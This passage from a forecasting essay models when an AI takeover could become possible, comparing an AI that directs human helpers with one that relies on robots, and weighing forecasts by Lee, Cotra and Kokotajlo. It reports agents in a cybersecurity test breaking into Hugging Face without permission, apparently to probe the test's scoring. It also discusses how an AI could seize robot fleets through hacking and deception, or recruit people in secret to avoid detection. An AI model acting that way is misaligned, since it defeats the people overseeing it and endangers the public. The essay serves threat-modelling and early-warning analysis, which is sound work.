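Setting *q* to 0.25 makes the median only about three years earlier, but it doubles the chance that takeover is possible by 2030. It raises the chance by 2045 by about an eighth. The early years therefore matter as well as the median when deciding how urgently to prepare.

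The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that the helper route never opens later than the machine route. This could be false if robots became good enough while an AI was still gathering people. Suppose that were true in 5 of the 20 percentage points for 2035. Helpers could then make a difference in 45% of futures instead of 40%, and the total with *q* at 0.25 would be 31% instead of 30%. So the formula slightly understates the risk.

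The second assumption is that *q* doesn't depend on the dates. This is harder to defend, because before robots replaced human helpers entirely, they would reduce the number of helpers an AI needed.

### How long would an AI have only people?

How much sooner a takeover could happen if people do the physical work depends mostly on the time between the arrival of competent AI and the arrival of machines that could do that work. Published views on this gap range from about a year to more than a decade.

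Timothy B. Lee gives one of the longest estimates. In his debate with Cotra, he estimated that it would take "a decade or longer" to get from a society of willing, AI-directed people to robots that could replace them, because robots and people will probably keep working together for a long time. For most jobs, he says, a simple machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as somebody puts the box of parts beside it. Companies will therefore have good reason to automate most of each job and keep paying a person to do the rest.

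Lee's other forecasts suggest that the gap could be much longer than ten years. According to Cotra, he wrote on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. His median for self-sufficiency is around 2076, which would leave a gap of 40 years. But takeover doesn't require robots to do everything, or to do it cheaply. An AI that needed only enough robots to guard its servers and replace its most important workers could stop relying on people well before Lee's date for self-sufficiency. Ten years is therefore a reasonable figure for his view, though the true gap for takeover could be shorter.

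Ajeya Cotra expects a shorter gap. In a 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, she proposes three milestones for the automation of any industry, based on what would happen to output if the people or the machines disappeared. Farming has not reached the first. Output would fall by 100% without people, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle, and probably by well over 90% without machines. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each produce little or nothing without the other.

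She applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. This gives six milestones altogether.

| Milestone | What it means | Cotra's guess for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | without people, machines can still produce something | in the next couple of years |
| Parity | losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people | a couple of years later |
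| Supremacy | output would rise if the people left | within another year |

She guesses that AI will reach research supremacy in about 2031. She thinks AI would probably be able by then to learn new skills, including operating robots and making chips, from far less data than it needs today. Reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require putting AI into enough workplaces and building enough machines for it to control.

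Self-sufficiency is close to production adequacy, because in both cases AI and its machines can carry on without people. In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficiency was more likely than not by early 2036. If AI becomes competent enough for takeover at around the time of research supremacy, her forecasts imply a gap of up to about five years between that competence and self-sufficiency. This inference is rough because she made the forecasts in separate posts and doesn't say when remote-worker AI will arrive. The assumption about timing could also be wrong, since an AI could be excellent at AI research and still bad at managing people.

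Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double about once a year at first, which supports a gap of several years. As manufacturers gained experience, robots would become cheaper, and the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. Going from 1 million robots to 32 million takes five doublings. If the growth rate doubled after each of them, this would take

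1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 ≈ 1.9 years.

If it didn't rise until after the fifth, it would take five years. Building the first million robots would take additional time. Damon Binder similarly forecasts tens of millions of robots within a few years, although he assumes neither superintelligence nor new technology.

Daniel Kokotajlo expects the shortest gap. He told 80,000 Hours that companies will automate AI research first and use it to reach superintelligence, while most people are still doing their jobs much as they do today. He expects a rush to build robots only after that. When Luisa Rodriguez asked how much regulation and slow adoption would delay this, he answered "Enormously", and said that was why it "takes a whole year" in *AI 2027*. His team guessed that superintelligence could change the economy five times faster than economies changed in wartime. The American synthetic rubber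 industry took four years to build during the Second World War, and at that speed it would have taken less than ten months.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that the factor of five is a guess. He notes in support that the best industrialists build factories much faster than ordinary good managers, which suggests that managers haven't reached any natural limit on speed. This gives some reason to expect a superintelligence to beat them, but not an estimate of by how much. Physical processes such as concrete setting would still take time, and part of an exceptional industrialist's advantage may come from money and a willingness to take risks.

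Kokotajlo's estimate of a year also starts at superintelligence, which comes after remote-worker AI. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not delayed it. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder is mid-2028. Adding his year to the 2030 date would put a robot economy about two and a half years after the Automated Coder. An AI competent enough for takeover should come between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, so even on his view the gap between that AI and a robot economy could be a little longer than a year.

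In *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, governments delay superintelligence by ten years. A delay like this could make human helpers more important, because if governments allowed remote-worker AI but held back superintelligence and advanced robots, an AI might have only people to do its physical work for most of a decade.

### Whose forecast changes most?

If the gap is longer than *d*, the average number of years that helpers save is

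*q* × (gap − *d*).

The table assumes that gathering people takes a year. It uses ten years for Lee, five for Cotra and one for Kokotajlo.

| View | Gap in years | Years saved if people are certain to be enough | Average years saved if *q* is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 10 or more | 9 or more | about 2 or more |
| Cotra | up to 5 | up to 4 | up to 1 |
| Kokotajlo | about 1 | 0 | 0 |

The averages combine very different results for success and failure. On Lee's view with *q* at 0.25, there is a three in four chance that helpers save no time and a one in four chance that they save at least nine years.

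Replacing robots with people changes the date most for forecasters who expect slow progress in robotics, and least for those who expect an intelligence explosion. Someone who isn't worried about takeover because they think useful humanoid robots are decades away has the most reason to reconsider. Kokotajlo's dates are already early, and including human helpers hardly changes them.

But forecasters who expect a long gap may also have reasons to expect a low *q*. Lee, for instance, thinks an AI would need tens of millions of people and doubts that they would accept the arrangement. A forecaster who expects superintelligence soon might expect a high *q*, because a superintelligence would be extremely persuasive, but would multiply it by only a short gap. The date moves a lot only for someone who believes both that robots will be slow to arrive and that people would go along with an AI's plans,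 and neither Lee nor Kokotajlo believes both.

Lee also gives a 10 or 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. In some of those futures, robots might also never be good enough for a takeover, so AI could take over only with people's help. Helpers would then affect whether takeover ever becomes possible, as well as when. For example, if there were a 15% chance that machines never made takeover possible, a *q* of 0.25 would make it possible in about 4 more futures out of 100.

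### What if AI brings the robots with it?

The dates for AI and robots are unlikely to be independent. Binder expects remote-worker AI to be able to operate robots, and points out that the methods behind progress in language and vision are already improving robotics. Language models can fly drones and program robot dogs, and developers use similar training methods to teach robots from recordings of people operating them. The two dates also share causes, such as investment. A financial crash that stopped companies from building data centres would probably hurt robot makers too.

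Correlation between the AI and robot dates matters when a forecaster calculates the chance of the machine route from separate forecasts for each. It doesn't change the formula if the forecaster has estimated that chance directly. The table assumes a 60% chance that competent AI arrives by 2035 and a 30% chance that capable robots do. For simplicity, it ignores superhuman science and the time needed to gather people. It compares independent dates with the strongest possible correlation, in which robots are ready by 2035 only if competent AI is too.

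| | Independent dates | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine route open by 2035 | 18% | 30% |
| Extra chance from helpers if *q* is 0.25 | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| Takeover possible by 2035 | 28.5% | 37.5% |

If the dates are correlated, a forecaster who treats them as independent would underestimate the chance of an early takeover and overestimate how much human helpers contribute to it.

The gap also depends on what holds robots back. Suppose the main obstacle is something AI can't quickly remove, such as learning to make motors that last for years, and capable robots arrive in 2045 whatever happens in AI. Competent AI would then have to rely on people for 15 years if it came in 2030, but for only five if it came in 2040. If the main obstacle is instead control software that AI can improve, the gap might be about three years whether AI arrived in 2030 or 2040, because manufacturers would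 still have to build the robots.

The robot tests described earlier support the shorter gap, but if humanoids wear out quickly, early AI would have to rely on people for longer.

### Fewer people, but less time to gain

A single value for *q* can't show how the helper route changes as robots improve. Organising 30 million people is much harder than organising 10,000, so *q* should rise as robots take over more of the work. But by the time an AI needs only 10,000 people, robots may be almost ready to replace them too.

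The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect. Each chance is the probability that an AI could organise the number of people in that row but no larger number in the table. The delay for gathering people is zero.

| Most people the AI could organise | Chance | Years before machines alone are enough | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 5% | 10 | 0.5 years |
| 1 million | 10% | 4 | 0.4 years |
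| 10,000 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 years |
| too few to matter | 50% | 0 | 0 years |

Helpers bring takeover forward by an average of 1.25 years in this example. Setting *q* to 0.5, the AI's chance of organising at least 10,000 people, and multiplying it by the full ten-year gap would give five years, which is four times too many. That calculation is wrong because only a very large group, not one of 10,000, could save the full ten years.

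Cotra's milestones help explain when people would lose their hold on AI. Until AI production reaches adequacy, it stops completely if people stop working. At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. A strike could still do a lot of damage, but people would depend on AI at least as much as AI depended on them. An AI might therefore find it easier to keep power near parity than several years earlier, even though it would still be using human workers. By supremacy, Cotra expects every country to depend on a fully automated military, and she thinks AI systems could then take over trivially if they wanted to. A forecaster who assumed takeover had to wait for supremacy would almost certainly put the date too late.

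### Is a competent remote worker competent enough?

The model uses the same *C* for both routes. It may be too early for the helper route, because organising people against armed resistance is harder than most remote jobs. If this takes a better AI that arrives *e* years later, the average saving falls to

*q* × (gap − *d* − *e*),

or to zero if the delays add up to more than the gap. With a five-year gap, one year for gathering people and two more for AI to become good enough, helpers save two years even when *q* is 1. With a one-year gap, they save nothing.

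Even published accounts of AI directing paid, willing workers may assume a more capable AI than remote-worker AI. In Kokotajlo's special economic zones, a superintelligence watches unskilled workers through their phones and tells them where each part goes. A remote-worker AI could give similar instructions, but it would probably miss more of the workers' mistakes. In a takeover, it would also have to deal with people who had changed their minds or were secretly talking to the police.

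A takeover that relies on machines might also require a more capable AI. Companies and armies will own the first large fleets of robots, so an AI would have to gain control of them and stop the owners from switching them off. If AI systems already ran the fleets, this might mostly take hacking and deception. The biggest advantage of robots over people seems to be that they don't have to be persuaded once the AI controls them. But it isn't obvious that taking over millions of guarded machines is easier than winning the support of a political movement.

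How long it takes to gather people depends on whether the AI can do it openly. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could in principle start directing human labour quite quickly, although regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the speed. If employers had already put AI in charge of their staff, an AI might have millions of people following its instructions on the day it became capable of takeover. In that case *d* would be close to zero for ordinary work. Persuading some of those people to guard a server hall against the army would take longer, and might be impossible.

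An AI recruiting in secret would have to start from nothing and avoid attention, so recruitment could easily take years. On Kokotajlo's timeline, robots or new inventions would probably be ready first. If Lee is right about robots, secret recruitment has more time to succeed, but the AI would have to recruit a very large workforce or wait until robots had reduced the number of people needed.

### When would people know?

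If takeover depends on robots, there will be some warning before it becomes possible, because somebody has to build factories, order gearboxes and hire workers, and market researchers already track humanoid shipments. Lee calls humanoid robots "a canary in the coal mine". If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would infer that people still had an essential role. He would conclude that his own forecast was too slow if cheap humanoids spread rapidly, even with fairly bad hands.

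His test makes sense for self-sufficiency, but it could be dangerously misleading for takeover. Suppose a government decides to act once factories are making a million humanoids a year, and the machine route opens three years later, leaving the government three years to prepare. If the helper route opens five years before the machine route, takeover is already possible two years before the government acts. A low robot count would still be good evidence that AI couldn't kill everyone and survive, but not that it couldn't take control.

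In her January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that people could also watch for an AI trying to become more self-sufficient, which she argues an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would do. This would work well against an AI that was secretly building its own power supply, but less well against one that let people run the power stations until it had taken control.

People may not notice when AI gains these abilities. Cotra doesn't think AI agents have reached research adequacy, because she expects that progress would stop within weeks if they had to work alone. But she isn't certain, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. No company would hand its research over to AI as soon as this could barely work, so the milestone could pass without anyone knowing. For the same reason, nobody is likely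 to find out by experiment when an AI first becomes able to direct a hostile workforce.

Accidents and failed attempts may be the clearest warnings. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last. The attack is evidence that large numbers of AI agents can act together without permission, which bears on *C*, but it leaves *q* as uncertain as before because it gives no information about whether people would do physical work for them.

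The helpers could also report the plot. If everyone who knows about it has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in time, a report is almost certain with 10,000 such people, about 63% likely with 1,000, and less than 10% likely with 100. These numbers are only a guide, because real conspirators influence one another and the authorities might not believe an informant. Replacing helpers who know about the plot with robots would make a report less likely, because fewer people could make one.
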